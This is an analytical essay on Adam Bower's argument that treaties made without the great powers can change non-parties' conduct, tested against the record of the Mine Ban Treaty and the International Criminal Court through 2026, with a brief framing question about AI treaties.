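# Adam Bower's "Norms Without the Great Powers" and AI treaties without the United States or China

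## Bower's argument that treaties can influence states that refuse to join

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that join it. Since the 1990s, coalitions of middle-sized states and campaign groups have concluded several major treaties over the objections of the most powerful governments. One, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Another, the Rome Statute of 1998, created the International Criminal Court (ICC) to try individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States, China and Russia belong to neither. Adam Bower, who teaches international relations at the University of St Andrews, argues that such treaties can change the conduct of powerful states that refuse to join.

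The argument began in Bower's doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Norm Development Without the Great Powers* (2012). A 2015 article in International Studies Review, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, applies the theory to mines alone, and a 2017 book with the same main title adds the ICC. Governments that want rules on advanced AI, or on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), may face a similar choice between a strict agreement without the United States or China and a weak one with them. Bower has not written about that choice. The later publications cover mines, the ICC and, increasingly, outer space, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to justify doing so separately.

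In this literature, a norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is acceptable. A great power is a state with enough military, economic and diplomatic weight to resist outside pressure. Here the term refers mainly to the United States, China and Russia. A non-party is a state that has not joined a treaty and has no legal duty under it. A non-great-power treaty is a binding multilateral treaty that states make without the great powers, often over their objections.

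### Why sceptics expect such treaties to fail

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expect rules to follow the interests of strong states, which can resist pressure and will join the treaties that suit them and disregard the rest. Institutionalists are more hopeful about cooperation because they think treaties let self-interested states make gains that none could make alone. But those gains usually depend on monitoring and penalties for cheating, and the strongest states hold most of the money, intelligence and leverage needed for both. Bower notes that critics have often derided treaties without these states as utopian and counter-productive.

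The best-known formal version of the worry comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were replying to the "managerial school", scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement and concluded that consultation and technical help work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the inference, because states choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

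What matters, on their account, is a treaty's depth of cooperation: how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth raises the temptation to cheat faster than it raises the benefits of the treaty. In a repeated game between two states, an agreement holds only if the one-off gain from cheating is no larger than the loss from the retaliation that follows:

u(cheat) − u(comply) ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × [u(comply) − u(no treaty)]

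Here u is a state's payoff in one period, n is the number of periods retaliation lasts, and δ is the weight a state gives the next period relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and start from tariffs of 100 percent on each side. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of only two periods of retaliation. Even a threat of endless retaliation can support a cut of at most about 37 percent.

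If deep cooperation needs credible retaliation, even a strict treaty without the great powers should have little effect on their behavior. A non-party has made no promise, so members have no bargain to suspend when it does what the treaty bans. Members of the mine ban also wouldn't start laying mines in response to a non-party's mines.

A related objection is that treaties may mostly attract states that would comply anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which governments agree not to restrict payments for current international transactions, using data on up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in about 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with about 76 percent for non-signatories. But among states that later signed, the share with restrictions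 fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in the run-up to signature, and their behaviour in the four years before signing was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. Von Stein concluded that, after allowing for unmeasured reasons to sign, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy, the commitment itself had little effect and the treaty mostly screened for governments that were going to comply.

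Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed both von Stein's logic and the statistics. If breaking a treaty would harm a government, governments that do not intend to comply should avoid signing, so a treaty that constrains its members should also screen them. They also argued that von Stein's estimator was statistically inconsistent, meaning that it would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. Simmons had earlier estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points, and von Stein's method roughly halved it. Simmons and Hopkins found that most of that difference came from modelling choices other than the correction for selection, including the treatment of time. Correcting for selection alone lowered the estimate for the first year after a state's last restriction from about 14 points to about 10. When they compared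 signatories with closely matched non-signatories, the effect was close to Simmons's original estimate.

The dispute is about the members of one monetary agreement, while Bower's most distinctive claim is about states that stayed out. Selection cannot explain that claim away in the same manner. If anything, von Stein's results suggest, less firmly than for signatories, that the hidden reasons for staying out also make a state less likely to comply, so a non-party that moves towards a treaty's rules is doing the opposite of what those reasons would predict. The objection from Downs and colleagues applies better to non-parties than the selection objection does, because a non-party may have given up only what it no longer wanted, in which case the treaty did not cause its restraint.

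### How pressure reaches a non-party

Bower works in the constructivist tradition, whose members hold that shared ideas about proper conduct partly shape what states want. On this view, governments use treaties to coordinate existing preferences, but a treaty can also introduce a new idea of what is acceptable. Bower's central concept is the nested social structure, meaning that every new treaty sits within older law and principles, many of which non-parties have already accepted.

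The laws of war, for example, forbid attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and the great powers accept that principle. But the principle is general, so a government can argue each time about how it applies. The drafters of the mine ban turned it into a precise rule about one weapon, reasoning that a mine set off by its victim explodes whether that person is a soldier or a child. A government outside the treaty can reject the rule, but it has more trouble rejecting the reasoning, because it relies on the same principle when it condemns its enemies.

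A government that refuses to join typically still endorses the treaty's aim. Its officials say that they too want to protect civilians, but that they have a special military need, safer equipment, or a better forum for negotiations. Before the mine ban treaty, mines were ordinary military stock and governments didn't have to justify having them. Now a government that keeps mines has to present them as an exception and justify them in terms of civilian harm, which is the treaty's subject.

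Critics can use those reasons to press a government to change. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver* (2020), describes rhetorical entrapment as an effort to force change by exploiting tensions between a government's words and its actions. These critics include campaign groups abroad and politicians at home. They ask officials who call mines indispensable when the army last used them, and they ask officials who say they share the goal of a mine-free world for a date. This can work on officials who do not believe in the ban, provided they dislike looking inconsistent and somebody whose opinion matters to them is listening.

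A government in that position looks for concessions that are easy to make. It may fund research into substitute weapons, stop exports, or limit use to one place or one type of mine. Each step makes the next one less of a military sacrifice, because the armed forces learn to manage without the weapon. Each step is also a public commitment, so a later government that wants to reverse course must justify breaking its predecessor's word as well as rejecting the treaty. In the United States, the process had gone far enough by 2014 that the Obama administration announced it would adopt almost all of the ban. A state that completes the process internalises the norm, which means it treats the norm as part of its own interests and no longer as an outside demand.

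The sequence can stop early if a government never endorses the treaty's aim, because its critics then have no contradiction to point out. A government that silences its press and opposition also faces fewer critics at home. The United States has an open legislature and active campaign groups, which make it a favourable case for entrapment despite being hard for outsiders to coerce. Evidence that it has moved therefore does not by itself show that the same pressure would work on China or Russia. States can also resist by accepting partial limits. Bower cautions that some non-parties have turned to alternative legal arrangements that narrow the conditions for using mines but keep the weapon lawful.

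### What Bower accepts as evidence

Membership totals are weak evidence of a treaty's influence on non-members. More direct evidence is conduct that differs from what a state would probably have done without the treaty. Because nobody can observe that alternative, Bower gives most weight to cases where influence seemed unlikely, with military interest, past practice and political opposition all favouring continued use. Bower calls mines a hard case because they were common and cheap, and governments regarded them as a matter of national defence. Bower adds in the thesis that both treaties sought to overturn an earlier consensus that had permitted very different behaviour.

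Another kind of evidence is how a state talks about its own violations. It may hide or deny the act, admit it but claim an exception, or openly defend it as legitimate. Only an open defense directly challenges the rule, since a government that lies about laying mines concedes that it needs to hide doing so. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, holding that a state which defends a breach by appealing to exceptions within a rule confirms the rule.

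Bower also looks at how others respond to a violation. If they protest, investigate and demand an explanation, the norm can remain intact or even become clearer, but silence suggests that the shared expectation no longer exists.

If compliance and denied violations both count as support for the norm, almost any record will seem to confirm Bower's argument. Bower answers that open rejection would count against it, and would be the most damaging sign. In that case, a state breaks the rule, publicly defends doing so, and either meets little resistance or is imitated by others. This could be observed, so it is possible to find evidence against the argument.

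The argument is too hard to disprove, though, if every denial counts as support for it. Governments may deny something to protect a secret operation, to avoid reprisals, or because they fear prosecution under the older law on indiscriminate attacks, which would apply even without the mine ban. A denial is evidence of the treaty's influence only when the same government used to do the same thing openly, or still speaks openly about comparable weapons that no treaty forbids. The more firmly a treaty is nested in principles that non-parties already accept, the more easily critics can use it against them, but the harder it is to tell whether the treaty or the older principles produced the change.

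Restraint in peacetime is similarly hard to interpret. A state that has internalised a ban and one that has had no recent use for the weapon have the same record until one of them fights a war in which the weapon would help. The difference shows in how they act when complying puts them at a disadvantage. It therefore makes sense to give the most weight in Bower's evidence to changes in stockpiles, exports and battlefield use, less to justifications, and the least to denials, unless the denials can be compared with an earlier period when the state spoke openly about the weapon.

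### How a reviewer received the book

Andrea Birdsall (2018), reviewing the book for the academic website E-International Relations, praised it chiefly for its theory and for examining what happens to such treaties after they enter into force, since much earlier work had covered only their creation. Birdsall thinks Bower makes a strong case that constructivism is the right approach to studying law's influence, and that the chapters on the two treaties give grounds for optimism. Bower found a stronger effect for the mine treaty than for the ICC, and Birdsall comes closest to criticizing the book in remarking that one or two factors can hardly explain the difference. Birdsall does not ask what would refute the theory.

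The review also describes a thought experiment in which Bower asks whether great-power support would have produced better results. Bower concludes that going ahead without it "has not, on balance, been detrimental" to either cause. Downs and colleagues offer some unexpected support for this conclusion. They reason that states expecting weak enforcement tend to agree on shallow terms, and a mine treaty acceptable to every great power would probably have been shallow. But Downs and colleagues also distinguish the depth a treaty prescribes from the depth it achieves. A total ban can be very deep on paper and among its members while the states with the largest arsenals change little. Whether those states did change has to be judged from each treaty's record.

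Bower and Birdsall differ slightly on how widely the argument applies. Bower's thesis presents strict treaties with incomplete membership as a workable route to norms in finance, trade, security, human rights and the environment. Birdsall says the cases give reason for optimism about humanitarian norms in particular. Birdsall's narrower reading fits the evidence better, because both of Bower's treaties grew out of a body of humanitarian law that the great powers had already accepted, and entrapment depends on prior acceptance of this kind. In a field where the strongest states have endorsed no comparable principle, campaigners would first have to persuade them to endorse one.

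## The ban on antipersonnel mines and the states outside it

The Mine Ban Treaty grew out of a failed attempt to ban mines by consensus. In 1995 and 1996 governments negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty that includes the great powers and lets any member block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed only on a revised protocol. It required antipersonnel mines to be detectable, and those outside fenced and monitored areas to self-destruct or deactivate themselves, but it did not ban the mines.

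That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. Fifty states and 24 observers attended the conference, according to Global Rift's newsletter history, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Governments that wanted a ban could now write one without those that didn't. Some campaigners propose the same route for autonomous weapons.

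The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997. It demanded the right to keep using mines in Korea, to take up to nine years to comply, to exempt antipersonnel mines packed together with antitank mines, and to withdraw from the treaty quickly in wartime. The other delegations refused, and the United States never signed. 122 states signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999.

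Members may not break the ban "under any circumstances" and cannot attach reservations to the treaty. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their mined land. They also may not help others do what the treaty prohibits, so the ban affects military cooperation with non-parties. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it has to wait until the war ends.

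### The record up to 2014

Bower's 2015 article describes a large drop in the use, production and export of antipersonnel mines. Fifteen states used them in 1998, but by 2014 the number was about two a year. Of the at least 50 states that had once produced them, only 12 kept the capacity. About 34 had exported them, but nobody had confirmed a transfer by any state after 1997. Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the treaty with a drop in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines.

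Several other things could have produced part of this decline. The end of the Cold War stopped much of the flow of cheap weapons to proxy wars. Fewer states were fighting along fixed fronts, where minefields are most useful, and richer armies were buying sensors and precision weapons that could replace mines for some purposes. The trade in mines was also shrinking before the treaty, because the United States had suspended exports in 1992 and other states followed. It had nearly stopped by the time the treaty was signed in December 1997, so the treaty cannot fully explain the halt.

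The destroyed stockpiles are better evidence that the treaty mattered to its members, since a government that has lost interest in a weapon can leave it in a warehouse. But they provide little evidence about the states that stayed out. The United States is the most detailed case among those states.

### The United States

American forces scattered mines in Kuwait and Iraq during the Gulf War of 1991. Congress suspended exports the following year, President Clinton called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, and production stopped in 1997. From 1991 to 2014 there were no public reports of American forces using the weapon, although the government later acknowledged using a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

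Clinton had also set a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces found suitable alternatives. The Bush administration dropped that goal in February 2004. It promised instead that after 2010 it would stop using persistent mines, which stay live until somebody sets them off or removes them, but it kept the right to use self-destructing mines anywhere and indefinitely. In 2014, the Obama administration gave up producing and acquiring antipersonnel mines, then renounced their use everywhere except the Korean Peninsula.

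In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower attributes this sequence to rhetorical entrapment, and the 2004 policy fits that explanation well. The Bush administration rejected the ban but defended its own rules as a better way to protect civilians, and so conceded that mine policy should be judged by harm to civilians. On Bower's account, the search for alternatives then changed doctrine, tactics and procurement, and by 2014 the government had in effect abandoned the weapon while still at war in several countries.

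The main rival explanation is that the American armed forces did not want mines in the wars they were fighting. In Iraq and Afghanistan their troops patrolled among civilians and moved constantly, so a minefield would have endangered them as well as the enemy. Bower's account better explains why Washington accepted formal limits when it could have simply not used mines. But the Korean exception counts against a strong version of his account, because the government kept the right to use mines only in Korea, the one place where American planners expected to need them to stop a large invasion.

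The policy was also easy to undo because it was not written into law. The Trump administration cancelled the Obama policy, and its own policy of January 2020 let commanders use antipersonnel mines outside Korea in exceptional circumstances, arguing that the old limits put American forces at a disadvantage against major adversaries. It kept the ban on persistent mines. The European Union objected publicly, but the objection did not change the policy. In April 2021 FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, was still asking Congress for a statutory ban without geographic exceptions. The Biden administration restored the earlier limits in June 2022 and promised not to transfer antipersonnel mines or help others use them outside the Korean context.

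Biden broke that promise in November 2024 by approving a shipment of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russia had begun to lead its attacks with infantry on foot and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. Officials stressed that the mines would become inert within days or weeks and that Ukraine had agreed not to lay them in populated areas. Campaigners protested at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia the following week (Human Rights Watch 2025).

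By Bower's standards of evidence, the officials' justification for the shipment partly supports the norm. They presented it as an exception and answered the objection about civilians before anyone could press it. They would have had little reason to do either in 1991. The shipment itself is harder to reconcile with the norm, because the United States had not exported mines for more than thirty years, longer than the treaty had existed, and it resumed transfers under the administration most sympathetic to the ban since Obama's.

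In a December 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden policy and ordered a new one that would lift the geographic limits on the use of mines. He defended mines as a way to multiply the strength of American forces. This comes closer to open rejection of the ban than anything in the record Bower studied.

Campaigners and allies may still have helped to bring about the 2014 policy, but the reversals are strong evidence against the idea that each concession makes it much harder for the next government to retreat. Two administrations reversed course by memorandum, and a third made an exception to its own rule once the weapon looked useful in a war it cared about. Critics did not make any of these decisions damaging enough to prevent them, and a government that had internalised the norm would have kept to it without that pressure.

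### China and Russia

Chinese officials say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but need a limited number of mines to defend long land borders. China attends the treaty's meetings as an observer, has voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and accepts the weaker CCW protocol. Bower's theory predicts this position for a non-party under pressure.

It is much less clear whether the formula has constrained China. China halted exports in 1996, before the treaty, and has not fought a major land war since its clashes with Vietnam in the 1970s and 1980s. Outside estimates once put its stockpile at about 110 million mines, while in 2014 Chinese officials put it below five million. That would be an enormous reduction if both figures were right, but the first was a guess, and the CCW protocol gave China a separate reason to discard older types. China also has no independent press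 or opposition to hold officials to the aims they say they share. Its record is compatible with Bower's account but gives it little support.

Russia's record is worse for the argument. Russian officials also used to speak of a mine-free world as a shared goal, but Russian forces laid mines in Chechnya both before and after the treaty took effect. They have used far more of them since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift, says that mass use has given Russia "an asymmetric advantage". The newsletter also reports that Landmine Monitor 2026, the latest annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists Russia among the states that appear to be making or developing antipersonnel mines.

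Even so, in 2022 Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of scattering small mines over the city of Donetsk and stressed the danger to civilians. Bower could fairly cite this as a sign that Moscow accepts the reasoning behind the ban when an enemy uses the mines. But the older law on indiscriminate attacks supports the same accusation, so it isn't evidence of the treaty's influence. Whatever Russian officials believe about the principle, it hasn't stopped their army from using antipersonnel mines.

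### Ukraine's suspension and the latest figures

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2006 and could not leave it during a war. When researchers reported in early 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered antipersonnel mines around Izium while Russia occupied the town, the government said that it respected its obligations and would study the findings. In June 2025 President Zelensky approved a decision to withdraw. The following month Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for. Landmine Monitor (2025) called the move unlawful, and Canada rejected it.

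In this case the same government changed how it spoke about the same weapon, which allows the kind of comparison that makes denials informative. In 2023 it still treated an accusation of use as something to answer. By mid-2025 it claimed a right to set the ban aside. It did so through a legal notice, and the protests from other members kept the rule itself clear. But the promise in the treaty covers "any circumstances", so a member that suspends it when attacked is claiming the exception that the drafters refused to write in. If other members came to accept that claim, the treaty would bind states only in peacetime.

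The newest figures show more users than Bower counted. Landmine Monitor 2026 found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report. Armed groups used mines in a dozen other countries. Five states is more than double the annual figure for 2014, but still a third of the figure for 1998. Neither the United States nor China is among the five. The US reversals have so far appeared in policy and transfers, not in reported use by its own forces.

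The same survey recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84 percent of them were civilians. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report on the findings, lists at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the toll.

But casualties are a poor measure of the norm. The count includes victims of unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, and many victims step on devices left years earlier. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, a rise of more than half, largely because civilians were returning to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. Together they account for half the world total, and only Myanmar's share is mainly evidence of current use. The withdrawals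 by European states cannot have contributed much to the total, since the first took effect in the last days of 2025.

### The withdrawal of five members

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in the spring of 2025 that they would leave the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between late December 2025 and 20 February 2026, when Poland's notice expired. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined over roughly the same period, and the treaty now has 162 members.

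Finland and Poland are especially important to the argument because Bower used both as examples of states that social pressure drew into the treaty. Both joined in 2012 after holding out for more than a decade, citing the defence of their territory. Finland then destroyed about a million mines. It now plans to acquire about a million new ones and restart domestic production, as Newdick (2026) reported in October in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the combined Finnish and Polish plans in the millions. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, objected on behalf of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence that the plan would endanger civilians and erode humanitarian protections.

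The five governments said openly that they needed antipersonnel mines to deter Russia because the security situation in their region had changed. By Bower's standards, this comes close to the most damaging kind of evidence, in which states openly defend a banned practice and others imitate them. Four of the five acted on a joint recommendation by their defence ministers, Finland followed within weeks, and Ukraine moved to leave that summer.

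Bower could fairly reply that the five states did not break the treaty. They gave notice and waited six months before leaving, as the treaty allows, and they promised to keep respecting the laws of war and protecting civilians. A government that thought the ban meaningless would have had less reason to do this. All five also border Russia or lie close to it, and no wider wave of withdrawals has followed. Others have protested too. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked states to recommit to ending the production, use and transfer of mines (Global Issues, *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty*, 2026). On this reading, the norm has weakened where the threat is greatest but still holds elsewhere.

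That reply answers the charge of collapse, but it doesn't support the claim about internalisation. If Finland and Poland had come to regard the ban as part of their own interests, they should have looked for other ways to meet a worse threat before giving up the ban. The Swedish Defence Research Agency examined why Finland changed its mind in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* (November 2026). It found that the most important factor was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine, though political shifts in the United States and Finland and domestic demographic and economic conditions also played a part. So Finland kept the ban while it judged mines dispensable and dropped it when that judgement changed, much as Downs and colleagues would have predicted for a commitment that had become more burdensome.

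A norm can have value even if it gives way under an extreme threat, and Bower never claimed that norms were unbreakable. Finland's thirteen years of membership led it to give up a stockpile that it now has to pay to replace. But the case suggests that the record on mines Bower describes, up to 2014, came from unusually favourable conditions, when few of the states under pressure expected to fight a land war against a strong army.

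The treaty still complicates military cooperation for states that have left it, whether or not they feel any shame about leaving. Finland has left, but Sweden, its close defence partner, remains a member and reads its duties strictly. Swedish forces therefore have to avoid helping Finland with a weapon that Sweden has banned. FOI expects this to make joint operations particularly difficult and urges the allies to find a solution quickly.

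## The International Criminal Court and the states outside it

The Rome Statute leaves non-parties more exposed than the Mine Ban Treaty does. A state outside the Mine Ban Treaty can keep using mines, and no court can enforce the ban against it. The International Criminal Court, established in The Hague in 2002, tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unable or unwilling to do so. Under Article 12(2) of the Statute, the Court may act if the suspect is a citizen of a member state or if the crime took place on a member's territory. It therefore has jurisdiction over an American soldier who tortures a prisoner in Afghanistan, which joined in 2003.

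The UN Security Council can also refer crimes in any country to the Court, member or not, and can halt a case for twelve months at a time. The Court can charge citizens of non-parties with aggression only if the Council makes such a referral. Under Article 27, sitting presidents and prime ministers have no immunity.

### Exemptions, then referrals

The United States and China voted against the Statute in Rome in July 1998. President Clinton signed it on December 31, 2000, but President Bush renounced the signature, citing fears that Americans would face unfair, politically motivated prosecution, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026).

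The Bush administration then sought exemptions by asking governments one by one to promise not to hand Americans over to the court without American consent. *A Court Worth Having?*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, explains that these deals were known as Article 98 agreements, after the provision of the Rome Statute on which they relied. About a hundred governments signed, some under threat of losing military aid. In June 2002 the United States also vetoed the renewal of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia, and the Security Council responded by protecting peacekeepers from non-party states against prosecution by the court for a year. The Council renewed this protection once. In 2004, soon after photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public, the United States could not find the votes to renew it again and gave up.

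*Arguing with Law*, a 2015 article by Bower, examines American legal arguments over the Court. The United States had a practical reason to want exemptions, since member states could arrest Americans whether or not Washington accepted the Court's authority. But it sought these exemptions through the Statute's own clauses, which by Bower's standards partly confirms the rule. The confirmation is weak because the United States wanted an exemption for all of its citizens.

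The Darfur referral is better evidence. Sudan was not a member, so in March 2005 the Court could act on the killings there only if the Security Council referred them to it. The United States wanted a separate tribunal, but it had declared the killings genocide six months earlier, and a veto would have blocked the only court ready to try them. The United States and China abstained, and Russia voted in favour. All three voted to refer Libya in February 2011. American officials helped to transfer two African suspects to The Hague, the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda in 2013 and Dominic Ongwen of the Lord's Resistance Army in 2015.

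None of this burdened the great powers much. Both resolutions shielded personnel of other non-party states from the Court if they took part in operations the Council had authorised. China received Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in Beijing in 2011 while the Court wanted him for genocide. In 2014 China and Russia vetoed a referral of Syria, whose government they supported. Russia had signed the Statute in 2000 but withdrew its signature in November 2016, two days after the Court's prosecutor described its control of Crimea as an occupation.

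### Mutual accommodation

In *Rough Justice* (2014), David Bosco called the relationship that developed in these years "mutual accommodation". The great powers stopped trying to block the Court everywhere and sometimes found it useful, while the Court avoided cases that would bring it into conflict with them. Its first prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, reassured Washington about his plans and declined to open formal investigations into British conduct in Iraq or into events in Gaza, Colombia and Afghanistan. All the investigations he did open were in Africa.

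Bower broadly agrees and, according to Birdsall's review in E-International Relations, adds that non-parties limited their own options by dealing with the Court. In 2005, for example, the United States let the Security Council refer a case involving a non-party's officials to the Court, which made it harder for Washington to argue later that the Court should never try such officials. Bower concludes that the Court's norms proved more resilient than many had expected, and that non-parties adapted to them in meaningful ways without fully internalising them.

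"Adaptation" fairly describes the American votes and the help with arrests. But until the Court investigated a great power or a close ally, nobody could tell whether these governments accepted its authority or only found it useful against others, because they would have behaved the same way in either case.

The prosecution of heads of state was already in dispute. Bower's 2019 article *Contesting the ICC* examines how African governments tried to suppress the cases against Bashir and Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and to write an exemption for sitting heads of state into the law. They did not get the exemption, but several of the court's member states let Bashir visit without arresting him, and the prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014 for lack of evidence.

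### The warrants for Putin and Netanyahu

In March 2023 the Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Ukraine had not yet joined but had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over its territory. President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to share evidence of Russian war crimes with the Court. IPS Journal calls this a sharp break, because the United States had long denied that the Court could try citizens of non-members. In November 2024 the Court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Biden called the decision "outrageous". The Court's jurisdiction again rested on territory, since Palestine had joined in 2015.

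This was a very clear contradiction between an American government's positions, the kind that entrapment is supposed to work on, but it produced no visible change in policy.

The Court rejected an Israeli appeal in December 2025. Nobody has arrested any of the three men. Mongolia received Putin in September 2024 and Tajikistan did in October 2025, though both are members of the Court. Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025. Judges found that Mongolia and Hungary had broken their duty to arrest, but could only report them to the other members. The warrants have still restricted travel. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in August 2023, after months of argument in South Africa over its duty to arrest him.

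### Sanctions and withdrawals

President Trump authorised sanctions on Court officials in February 2025, starting with the chief prosecutor. In December 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio added two judges who had voted against Israel's appeal. In *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, Rubio (2025) objected that the Court was pursuing Israelis without Israel's consent. In July 2026 he announced a campaign to dismantle the Court. According to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*, the measures under consideration included calling on members to withdraw and pressuring those that rely on American protection. In August he imposed sanctions on the Court's president, Tomoko Akane. Shelton (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW, in *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior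 lawyer*, that only Russia had done so before.

On 9 October the United States put the whole Court on its sanctions list. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that a 180-day licence allows the Court to keep operating, so the sanctions are due to take full effect on 7 April 2027. They will cut the Court off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies. ABC News reports that 13 current and former staff are under individual sanctions and that payments to victims are already late. One medical project for victims is delayed by more than a year because a partner organisation pulled out.

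The campaign has also had some effect on membership. By September 2026 Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad had announced that they would leave, as Quell (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. By late November ABC News had counted seven announcements over the past year. Chad is the clearest case of American influence. Its foreign minister said that an American official had asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and it announced its withdrawal four days later. Chad also complained that the Court's work was "limited and uneven" and too focused on Africa, according to The Straits Times' *Chad joins growing list of countries to withdraw from ICC* (2026). Venezuela had been under investigation by the Court since 2021. The Court has also had internal troubles, and its members removed the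 chief prosecutor in 2026.

A withdrawal takes effect a year after a state notifies the United Nations. The Court still had 125 members on 7 December 2026, as many as before the announcements, so none of the announced withdrawals appears to have taken effect. Hungary gave notice in 2025, but a new government reversed the decision before the withdrawal took effect (Human Rights Watch, *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC*, 2026). Before the current wave, only Burundi and the Philippines had left, in 2017 and 2019. Leaving does not end the Court's jurisdiction over earlier crimes, and in March 2025 the Philippines handed its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, to the Court.

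### Legal objection or outright rejection

American officials still have a legal argument, which Marc Weller sets out in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). Traditionally no international body may judge a state without its consent, and Washington extends this principle to trials of a state's citizens. Weller answers that any state may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil, and for the gravest crimes wherever they took place, so states should be able to pool these powers in a shared court. In a case about Myanmar, the Court's judges went further. They held that the 120 founding states could create an institution whose legal existence even outsiders must recognise, much as the founders of the United Nations had, a comparison Weller finds "somewhat daring".

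If the United States objected only to the court's jurisdiction over nationals of states that have not consented to it, this would do little harm to Bower's argument. The United States would still accept that atrocities are crimes and that someone should prosecute them, but disagree about which court may do so. Further exemptions or credible trials at home could resolve the dispute.

Since July 2026, however, American policy has gone well beyond an objection about consent. When Rubio announced the October sanctions, he said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC". On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In it they called the immunity of heads of state indisputable and abuses by the Court impermissible, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия, Китай и США выступили с совместным заявлением о МУС* (2026), a Russian news report. Three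 great powers now back the demand that African governments failed to win a decade earlier.

The declaration does more damage to the norm than Rubio's threats. Under the consent argument, the Court could still try a member state's own president, but under the immunity argument it could not try any sitting leader. The declaration also removes the contradiction in Biden's position, because it would protect both Putin and Netanyahu. In his account of entrapment, Bower assumes that a government embarrassed by a double standard will move towards the principle. But a government can also become consistent by abandoning the principle, as Washington has done here.

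The United States may still settle for less than destroying the Court. The State Department described the 180-day licence as time for members to make progress on American concerns, which suggests a bargain over exemptions. The United States has not defended genocide or war crimes as legitimate, but it now openly rejects this Court's authority to judge Americans, American allies and sitting leaders.

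Other states have met this open rejection with the kind of resistance that, by Bower's test, limits the damage. Six of the G7 states, Denmark and the Netherlands rejected the sanctions in a joint statement, as Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026) reports. On 7 December the court's members unanimously set terms for talks on lifting the sanctions, without adopting the American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders (Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026)). But some members had earlier circulated talking points that included giving up the power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Reuters also links to a report that judges have closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have examined American troops. Washington had sought that result for years, though the judges may have had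 other reasons for their decision.

The sanctions show that the Court can create problems for powerful governments, which would have no reason to attack an irrelevant institution. They don't show that those governments have moved towards the Court's norms, and Bower's argument depends on such movement.

### Why the Court has done worse than the mine ban

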